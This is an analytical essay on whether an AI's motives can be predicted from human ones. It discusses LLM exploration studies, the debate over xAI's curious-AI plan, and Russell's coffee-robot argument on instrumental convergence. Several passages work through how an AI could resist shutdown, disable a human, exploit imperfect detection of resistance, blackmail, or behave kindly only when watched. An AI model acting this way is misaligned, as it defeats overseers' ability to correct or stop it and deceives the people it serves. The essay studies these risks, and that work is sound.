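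Companies greatly increased this later training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account had become less accurate, though this is only an impression. They also think it could plausibly become much less useful, particularly if developers train AI systems to do work that people have hardly written about, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data. A better test would compare versions of one AI model after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and measure whether steering its emotion vectors still changes its decisions as much. If the effect faded with more training, the strong claim would be more plausible for future systems than for current ones.

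### How people and models explore

Researchers can use lever games to directly compare how people and language models explore. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek text versions of two games that psychologists had already tried on people. In one, 45 people chose between two levers ten times per game, and the levers' average payoffs stayed the same throughout. In the other, 31 people chose among four levers 300 times while the average payoffs slowly drifted.

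Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring in such games. In random exploration, a player's choices simply vary. In directed exploration, the player picks a lever because its payoff is uncertain. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues gave each lever the score

estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty + ρ (only for the lever pulled last).

They then worked out which values of φ and ρ best explained each player's choices, and how closely the choices followed the scores. People showed directed exploration (a high φ), a habit of repeating the last choice (a high ρ), and random exploration (choices that followed the scores only loosely).

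People and models chose the better-looking of two levers at similar rates, 89 percent of the time for people and 84 to 96 percent for the models. But models that didn't reason before answering showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Reasoning generally brought models closer to people. Gemini 2.5 Flash came near the human level of directed exploration, while OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded it.

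When the payoffs of four levers changed over time, even the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. Models tended to commit to a lever early, as if the payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after a lot of evidence of change. People adapted better and came closest to the winnings from always choosing the best lever, but reasoning brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 fairly close to the human results. An observer who saw only the winnings might wrongly conclude that these models explored as people do.

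In ordinary lever games, each pull both earns money and provides information. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Players had four buttons that lit up red or green. One button lit up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the unusual button, and only this answer counted.

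Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the unusual one. If a player presses a button once and it lights up red, its chance rises to

0.9 × 0.25 ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 37.5 percent.

If the button lights up green, its chance of being the unusual one falls to about 6 percent. The best strategy is always to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the unusual one. A player who prefers novelty would do worse, because they would press buttons they had tried less often.

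The 46 people who completed the experiment gave the right answer about 61 percent of the time, and the best models did about as well. A perfect player would score 67.8 percent. To find out where players went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each would have been right had they drawn the best possible conclusion from their presses. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions as well as people or better. But every model chose its presses worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy lost to poor choices of presses by only 3.0.

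Models and people can reach the same overall score with different strengths. Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning made the models' strategies more human-like, and that activity inside one open model followed the belief changes that their account of its behaviour predicted. But they caution that similar behaviour may not be enough to show that a model and a person use the same computations.

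In other experiments, models hardly explored. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two levers that gave rewards equally often. They almost always started with the one labelled X and tended to stick with it. At settings that keep a model's output close to its most likely answer, DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3 percent of unsuccessful pulls. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to a worse lever unless the instructions told them to explore. Neither result looks like a human love of novelty or a sensible calculation of the value of another try.

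A model's written reasoning may also describe exploration that its choices don't show. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), researchers used one model to rate how strongly a reasoning model's written reasoning expressed an intention to explore, then compared these ratings with the options the reasoning model proposed. A stronger stated intention did not go with rarer or more novel proposals, and it was only weakly related to how much new ground they covered. As with Claude's account of its own arithmetic, the model may have learned how people describe a process without learning to carry it out. When the researchers gave the model a tool that estimated uncertainty, its stated intentions matched its choices better.

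These results give the strong claim some support in the case of curiosity, since models trained on so much writing by curious people don't reliably explore as people do. But the tasks are narrow, and an inherited curiosity might not show in a game with abstract levers. Anthropic's researchers found a representation of curiosity in Claude, so it should be possible to look for the drive more directly by steering Claude towards curiosity during a lever game. If Claude then began to try unknown levers even on its last pull, when it could no longer use what it learned, that would be evidence of a state that works like a drive. If it only wrote more enthusiastically about exploring, that would suggest it had learned how curious people talk but not the drive itself.

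## Predicting AI motives from human ones

Language models resemble people in some ways and not in others, so we can't predict what they will do just by asking what a person would do in their place. Asking what behaviour success requires, as *If Anyone Builds It* recommends, is a better start, but it doesn't help us much to predict what a system will do once it has succeeded.

The difference between a job and a drive suggests a fuller method. We can identify the job that a task requires, list the mechanisms that could do it, and predict the behaviour that all of them would produce. We should withhold judgement on anything that only the human mechanism would add, such as enjoyment, losing interest after a while, or valuing the thing for its own sake.

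Suppose a company gives an AI system a month to find out why the batteries it makes fail early. Nobody knows the answer, and at least four mechanisms could lead the system to discover it.

| Mechanism | Before it finds the cause | After it finds the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating what each fact is worth | runs the most useful tests | stops |
| A reward for novelty | runs tests, some of them useless | turns to anything unfamiliar |
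| A trained habit of investigating failures | runs the usual tests | stops until another battery fails |
| Imitating engineers | runs the tests engineers run | does what engineers usually do next |

All four would lead the system to open up dead batteries and follow up odd results, so we can predict that behaviour fairly confidently, but not what the system will do with its spare time once it has the answer. A human engineer might be sick of batteries by the third week, or so fascinated that she keeps working on them at the weekend, but the task gives us no reason to expect either from the AI.

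The method depends on a complete list, and the list may leave out some unfamiliar mechanism. It is also easy to name a job the task doesn't require. For example, if the cause of the failures is in a manual, the system only has to look it up. Similarly, Gwern notes that in a world that never changes, a system can memorise the best response to everything.

### Would a curious AI keep humans around?

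When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought such an AI would be on humanity's side because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi, which is the idea that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what the opposite is, so a small disturbance could flip it to that opposite.

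Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations instead. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually know a lot about them and want to learn something else.

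Soares similarly objects that keeping humans around is an inefficient way to satisfy curiosity. Only some ways of studying something leave it unharmed, and human curiosity can also lead to harm. In 1844, hunters on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair of great auks for a dealer who wanted specimens, which had become valuable because the birds were so rare. So an AI with exactly our curiosity could still be dangerous if it lacked the other things that usually restrain us.

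Alexander also doubted that anyone could make an AI maximally curious in the intended sense. Suppose developers reward an AI for acting curious, and it then finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, a goal it could best reach by emptying the solar system so that there was nothing left to be ignorant of. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world harder to know. In training, both AIs would seem curious in the way Musk wants. Viteri and colleagues' analysis of artificial agents supports this worry, since several plausible rewards for curiosity favoured watching random colours over finding something out.

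Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect, but he didn't think curiosity would protect against it. If the effect were real, a curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities. He thought an AI that follows orders would be safer, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop, while an AI whose only goal is discovery would have no reason to listen.

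Musk has kept to the idea, calling a maximally curious AI "the safest AI" in a widely shared video quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

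Musk defended the argument at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which he said requires being curious and existing, because nobody can understand anything if they don't exist. He concluded that an AI with this mission would want intelligence to spread and would want to see where humanity goes. But the premise about existing relies on the same reasoning as the coffee robot example. It gives the AI a reason to preserve itself, and a reason to preserve people only if they help it understand the universe.

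Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that we have set up protected areas for chimpanzees, although we could have wiped them out. That is true, but many people who support these reserves care about chimpanzees as well as finding them informative, so the reserves are weak evidence of what curiosity alone would lead to. A reserve is also very different from the growing human civilisation that Musk hopes for.

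When Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms, Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that maximises something compares each option with the best alternative, not with a trivial one. Suppose it expects to learn 1 unit a year from a planet of bare rock, 10 from human civilisation, and 50 from artificial societies it could build. It would replace us with those societies because it would learn more from them, even though it learns ten times as much from us as from rock.

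Musk's better argument is that getting rid of humanity would make room for only a few more robots, all much alike, and would destroy information that exists nowhere else. In the example, if the AI had already built societies on a million planets, one more might teach it only 2 units a year, and it would do better to keep humans for their 10. The argument holds only while people teach the AI more than the next best use of Earth would, which may no longer be true after it has watched us for a thousand years. Mowshowitz adds that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. He also notes that if it doesn't matter whose mind understands the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

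Patel also asked why an AI that seeks the truth in physics would care about people, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk said that the physicists couldn't escape the systems they were in. Even so, their work shows that pursuing the truth very well in one field doesn't determine what else someone values or whom they work for.

Musk told Patel that these were only probabilities, that trying was better than not trying, and that humans would not remain in charge of something vastly more intelligent. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he has since told the staff of Cursor, a coding company he had recently bought, that SpaceXAI (as xAI is now known) must build technology that controls AI automatically before its rivals do. His call for a separate safeguard suggests that even he doesn't rely on curiosity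 alone.

### Would an AI that never evolved leave us alone?

People also draw reassuring conclusions from the differences between AI and humans. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that we confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. But orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. AI systems haven't gone through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or to want to take over.

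They are right that intelligence doesn't imply an urge to dominate. But by the reasoning Soares applies to curiosity, an AI could lack the urge and still show the behaviour. Stuart Russell made this point in an online exchange about the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

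If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability p, the robot can expect

leaving the human alone: 1 − p

pressing the button: 1.

It presses the button however small p is, although nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a wish to live.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they or other robots might retaliate. If pressing the button leads to retaliation that stops the robot with probability r, pressing it is worth 1 − r, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever r is greater than p. With a 1 percent chance of being switched off and a 5 percent chance of being stopped by retaliation, its expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 0.95 if it attacks. Russell answered, fairly, that this was a different problem from the one he had described. Zador's version is more like the present world, but our safety in it depends on our ability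 to fight back, and r would shrink as machines became more powerful.

LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers could include a penalty for harming people. In the example, any penalty larger than p is enough. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. But the robot might also lock the kitchen door or give the human a false delivery time, and a penalty for pressing the button would cover neither. Russell's main evidence was that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had maximised clicks and later stopped, so capable people had already given a very influential system the wrong objective.

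LeCun also suggested that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would dominate others too. This seems doubtful. Orangutans may not plan far enough ahead to see what power could do for them. People also do terrible things for money, even though it is mostly useful for getting other things.

Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can close the gap between what they tell a machine to pursue and what they want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell would not. By that point, they were no longer arguing about whether an AI would have an urge to dominate.

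The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues against the instrumental argument itself in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress, 2026). A chess program pursues checkmate in a sense, but none resists being unplugged one move before winning, because its goal is limited to the game. Boudry thinks developers should limit future systems' goals in the same way, so that a system does a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

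The chess program does nothing to keep itself running, because nothing in its calculations represents the plug. But this can't reassure us about a system that plans in the real world, where its predictions have to include switches and people. Boudry accepts that such systems could have more complex aims and expects their designers to keep those aims conditional. His argument therefore depends on developers being able to install the goals they choose, and the CoinRun agent shows how they can fail to do so without noticing.

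One of his suggested safeguards is to set the robot's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. But a robot rewarded only on delivery also gets nothing if it is switched off early, so the rule would make it indifferent between complying and being caught resisting. If its designers notice resistance only 90 percent of the time, resisting earns 10 percent of the delivery reward on average and complying earns nothing, so the robot resists. A reward for complying would work better, as long as it wasn't so large that the robot tried to get itself switched off.

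According to Boudry's summary of *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, AI development today is more like the domestication of animals than like natural selection, because people choose which systems to copy and prefer friendly, obedient ones. He allows that machines could become as hard to get rid of as weeds if they copied themselves in the wild for many generations. The comparison with domestication is helpful, but breeders can select only for what they observe. If they keep the dogs that stay off the sofa while someone is watching, some of those dogs will still jump on it when nobody is there.

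Boudry also dismisses the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments as role-play, in which the model continued a story full of hints. He may well be right about the mechanism, but he adds that role-play that amounts to deception is reason enough to keep such systems away from people's emails and bank accounts. So even if he is right, we should expect some of the same behaviour that a survival instinct would produce.

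Others infer too much from the same experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum in January that evolution has shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents have shown they "can acquire the will to survive". But lying doesn't prove a will to survive, even if everything with that will learns to lie. A model might lie to finish a task, or because characters in its position usually do.

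### Kindness

Anyone hoping for a friendly AI faces the same difficulty, because good behaviour can come from different motives. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer. He may care about honesty, or he may only want to protect his business.

If a shopkeeper only wants to protect his business, he will treat some customers differently. Suppose cheating a customer brings him 10 today but costs him 2 on each of that customer's later visits. He will then be honest with anyone he expects to return more than five times, and cheat tourists. Neighbours who shop there regularly might think him honest for decades.

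An AI, like a person, could be kind because it cares about people, because kindness gets it approval, because it follows a rule, or because it imitates kind people. Any of these motives would make it treat users in much the same way when they are watching and can reward it or shut it down. To find out more, we would have to see how it treats someone who can do nothing for it, when being kind would leave it worse off and it believes that nobody will ever know. It is hard to make a capable model believe this, because it may suspect a test.

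Revenge is easier to recognise as a drive. A calculating agent might threaten people because a reputation for hitting back can deter enemies, but people sometimes take revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. Byrnes uses this to argue that they are not acting on a calculation of its benefits. Kindness sometimes goes equally far beyond what is useful, as when people leave money to strangers in their wills.

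An AI that doesn't feel kindness would not necessarily be cruel. A nurse who follows a good protocol can be gentler at the end of a night shift than one who relies on sympathy, because sympathy fades with fatigue. To predict whether an AI will stay kind in new circumstances, we need to know whether its reason for being kind will still apply. It may not if the AI is following a rule that doesn't cover the new case, or if it was kind to win approval and approval no longer matters.

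Human decency also depends on social norms and institutions, not only on what people feel. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 paper, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that AI systems remain free of the norms and institutions that constrain people. An AI that had inherited an average person's motives would therefore still lack much of what makes people behave well, particularly if nobody could punish it.

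### Why the analogy works better for animals

Even if we can't infer an AI's motives from its behaviour, we have some reason to infer an animal's when it is closely related to us. After a fight, chimpanzees often kiss and embrace their opponents. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this reconciliation, and argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind their behaviour are probably similar too. He coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to see human-like traits in animals that have them.

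The philosopher Elliott Sober explained why relatedness matters. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike, and we know what mechanism produces the behaviour in humans. If chimpanzees have the same mechanism, it could have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If they have a different one, evolution must have produced the behaviour in two separate ways. A shared mechanism requires fewer changes, so it is the better explanation, other things being equal. The argument gets weaker for more distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than half a billion years ago and was probably something like a worm, so an octopus that solves puzzles may well do so by a different mechanism.

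A robot that learned entirely from its own trials shares no ancestor with us. Its behaviour can resemble ours because it faces the same problem, just as bats and insects both have wings because both fly. This resemblance gives us some reason to expect the same function, but much less reason to expect the same mechanism.

Language models may pick up human-like traits from our writing, as the persona selection model suggests. But training on text does not copy the brain processes that produced it. Claude, for example, learned to explain addition as people do but added numbers by a different method. The analogy with people should therefore be most reliable for patterns that are common in writing, such as how someone under pressure justifies cutting corners, and least reliable for processes that people rarely describe.

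### Humans as evidence

In 2022, Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the theorems about power-seeking, and Quintin Pope argued that researchers who want AI systems to have good values pay too little attention to people. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we can study, and they learn many of their values. The genome can't describe the particular children a person will have. It builds a brain with fairly crude rewards, and most parents somehow come to love their own children. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed someone they loved, which shows that they have come to care about something other than the reward that trained them.

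Turner and Pope say that some process must produce people's love for their children, and that if we understood it, we might learn how to build something similar. Soares rejects a different inference, that an AI will love its makers because people love their children.

One objection is that people care about others because evolution favoured empathy among our ancestors, and AI systems will have no such history. Defenders of Turner and Pope answer that evolution explains why people have a learning process that leads to empathy, but not how the process works. A similar process might work in AI without that history, just as the Wright brothers flew without breeding birds. Other critics think people are decent to one another mainly because they have roughly equal power, whereas a superintelligence would have much more power than people. But parents care for children who have much less power than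 they do, and some vegans give up foods they like for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them.

People also vary a lot, which one defender of the argument finds hopeful. Choosing the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no decisions, because halving a thousand ten times leaves about one. If so little selection makes so much difference, there may be plenty of room to improve on the typical human. But someone has to make those decisions correctly, and a person who behaves well only out of self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper, would pass most tests of kindness. The variation also shows that one kind of brain can produce both saints and torturers, so giving an AI human-like motives wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

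So far, the argument is more useful as a plan for research than as a basis for prediction. Nobody has explained in detail how children learn to care about others, and some critics say that the many people who have looked for the mechanism have found only explanations they wouldn't trust to carry over to an AI. People also get around their own feelings, for instance with drugs, and an AI that could edit itself might do this far more easily.

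Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested in 2022 that people should compare future AI with several things at once. Present AI systems are the natural starting point, but new abilities can appear without warning as systems grow. Humans have abilities that AI may gain, such as mastering tools, learning a subject from one textbook and pursuing a plan for months. An ideal optimiser, which always does whatever best achieves its goal, helps us spot dangers that the other two comparisons don't suggest. For example, we could use it to predict that a model trained to produce likely text would repeat popular falsehoods. But real networks don't optimise perfectly, and this comparison ignores how they learn.

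Steinhardt gave humans only limited weight as a guide to AI, because they are a single example and we think of them so readily that we probably rely on them too much already. One of his readers objected that the comparison with humans had an excellent record, since it correctly suggested that brain-like networks would succeed and would need a long education. Another pointed out that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a network confidently and wildly wrong about what the image shows. Both readers seem right, but their points are about how AI systems become capable and how their failures can differ from ours, and tell us little about motives.

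Comparisons with humans, ideal optimisers and present models are most useful where they lead to different predictions. For example, an AI might learn that an equally good system is going to replace it. A person in its position would probably be upset and might resist. An ideal optimiser that cared only about its task would step aside. Present models do one or the other, depending on the model and the instructions. Someone who used only one of these comparisons would be far too confident about what the AI would do, and would not see that the case needs testing.

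### The opposite mistake

People who have learned to distrust human comparisons can also go wrong by assuming that a machine must think inflexibly or without imagination. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because it would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He still won the match and concluded that the machine's thinking was inflexible. He thought he had a few years left before a machine could beat him, but he lost the rematch the following year.

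Kasparov was partly right about Deep Blue, which had no intuitive feel for a position and no passion for chess. It examined an enormous number of possible continuations and scored them fairly crudely. A human player who lost the feel for a position would play terribly, but Deep Blue didn't need it. Modern chess programs include networks that judge positions without searching ahead, and they play worse without them. So the same part can be essential in one design and unnecessary in another.

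Yudkowsky and Soares think that anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism both rest on the assumption that a mind has to work like ours if it works at all. Anthropomorphism is concluding that a machine must be like us because it works, and mechanomorphism is concluding that it can't work because it isn't like us. They find both mistakes in *The Matrix*, where the machines are too cold to have feelings and are also disgusted by humans.

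Yudkowsky and Soares also reject mechanomorphic arguments for their own conclusion. Some people fear that an AI will wipe us out while blindly carrying out an instruction, like a runaway lawnmower that doesn't understand what its owner wants. But a system that predicts the world well would know what its owner meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that it won't care, and better understanding would not fix that.

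Assuming that a machine can't have anything like an emotion would be equally mechanomorphic. Anthropic's researchers would have had no reason to look for desperation in Claude if they had assumed this.

### Moral status

Sometimes we want to know an AI's motives out of concern for the AI, rather than to predict what it will do. If it really feared being switched off, switching it off might wrong it.

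In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was working on, was sentient (roughly, able to have feelings). The philosopher Jonathan Birch found this alarming. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he points out that LaMDA's text alone had persuaded an expert, and asks us to imagine an inexperienced user facing a system with a human face and voice.

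Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call the underlying difficulty the gaming problem. Scientists who study animals look for signs of feeling, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound or will give something up to get a painkiller. A language model has learned from text full of such signs and of descriptions of feelings that people find believable. According to a passage published by YFile (2023), York University's news site, a model can game these criteria without intending to deceive anyone, or intending anything at all, because its job is to write what a person might write. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* distinguishes two possible explanations for the signs, that the system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us. An octopus that guards an injured arm has never read about pain, so the second explanation can't explain its behaviour.

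The passage in YFile also describes what would count as real evidence, using the example of a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever anyone asks for, even advertising copy. This would be harder to explain as imitation, since a human copywriter wouldn't do it. But a fault in training could also make a model obsessive, and we would still have to find out why it kept returning to that topic. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have suggested testing an AI that has never had access to information about consciousness. That would rule out imitation, but it would be very hard with a language model because feelings come up in almost everything people write.

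The gaming problem weakens the evidence that a model has feelings, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks them. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism’s Revenge* raises the possibility that consciousness has a radically different basis in other beings than in us. If so, finding no human-like machinery in an AI wouldn't show that it lacks feelings either. An AI might also resist shutdown ingeniously without feeling anything.

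We can also ask whether a system that wants to continue has an interest in continuing, so that shutting it down would be bad for it. Many philosophers think that only a being with feelings can have interests. Others think it is good in itself for a being to get what it wants, but they usually count only the things it wants for their own sake. Someone who wants to catch a bus only to get to an interview loses nothing if the bus breaks down and a friend drives her there on time. Likewise, if the coffee robot wants to stay on only so that the coffee arrives, and it is shut down but another robot brings the coffee, the first robot has lost nothing it wanted for its own sake.

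But an instrumental wish to live can matter a great deal in people. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we have reason to go on living because we want to do things that require us to be alive, such as finishing a novel or bringing up a child. A dying novelist may want more time only for the sake of her book, and most of us would still think her death is bad for her. Unlike the robot, she wants to do the work herself, and would hardly be consoled to hear that someone else will finish the book just as well. An AI that gladly hands over to an equally good successor is more like the robot. An AI that had feelings and wanted to do the work itself would lose something that even a perfect successor couldn't make up for.
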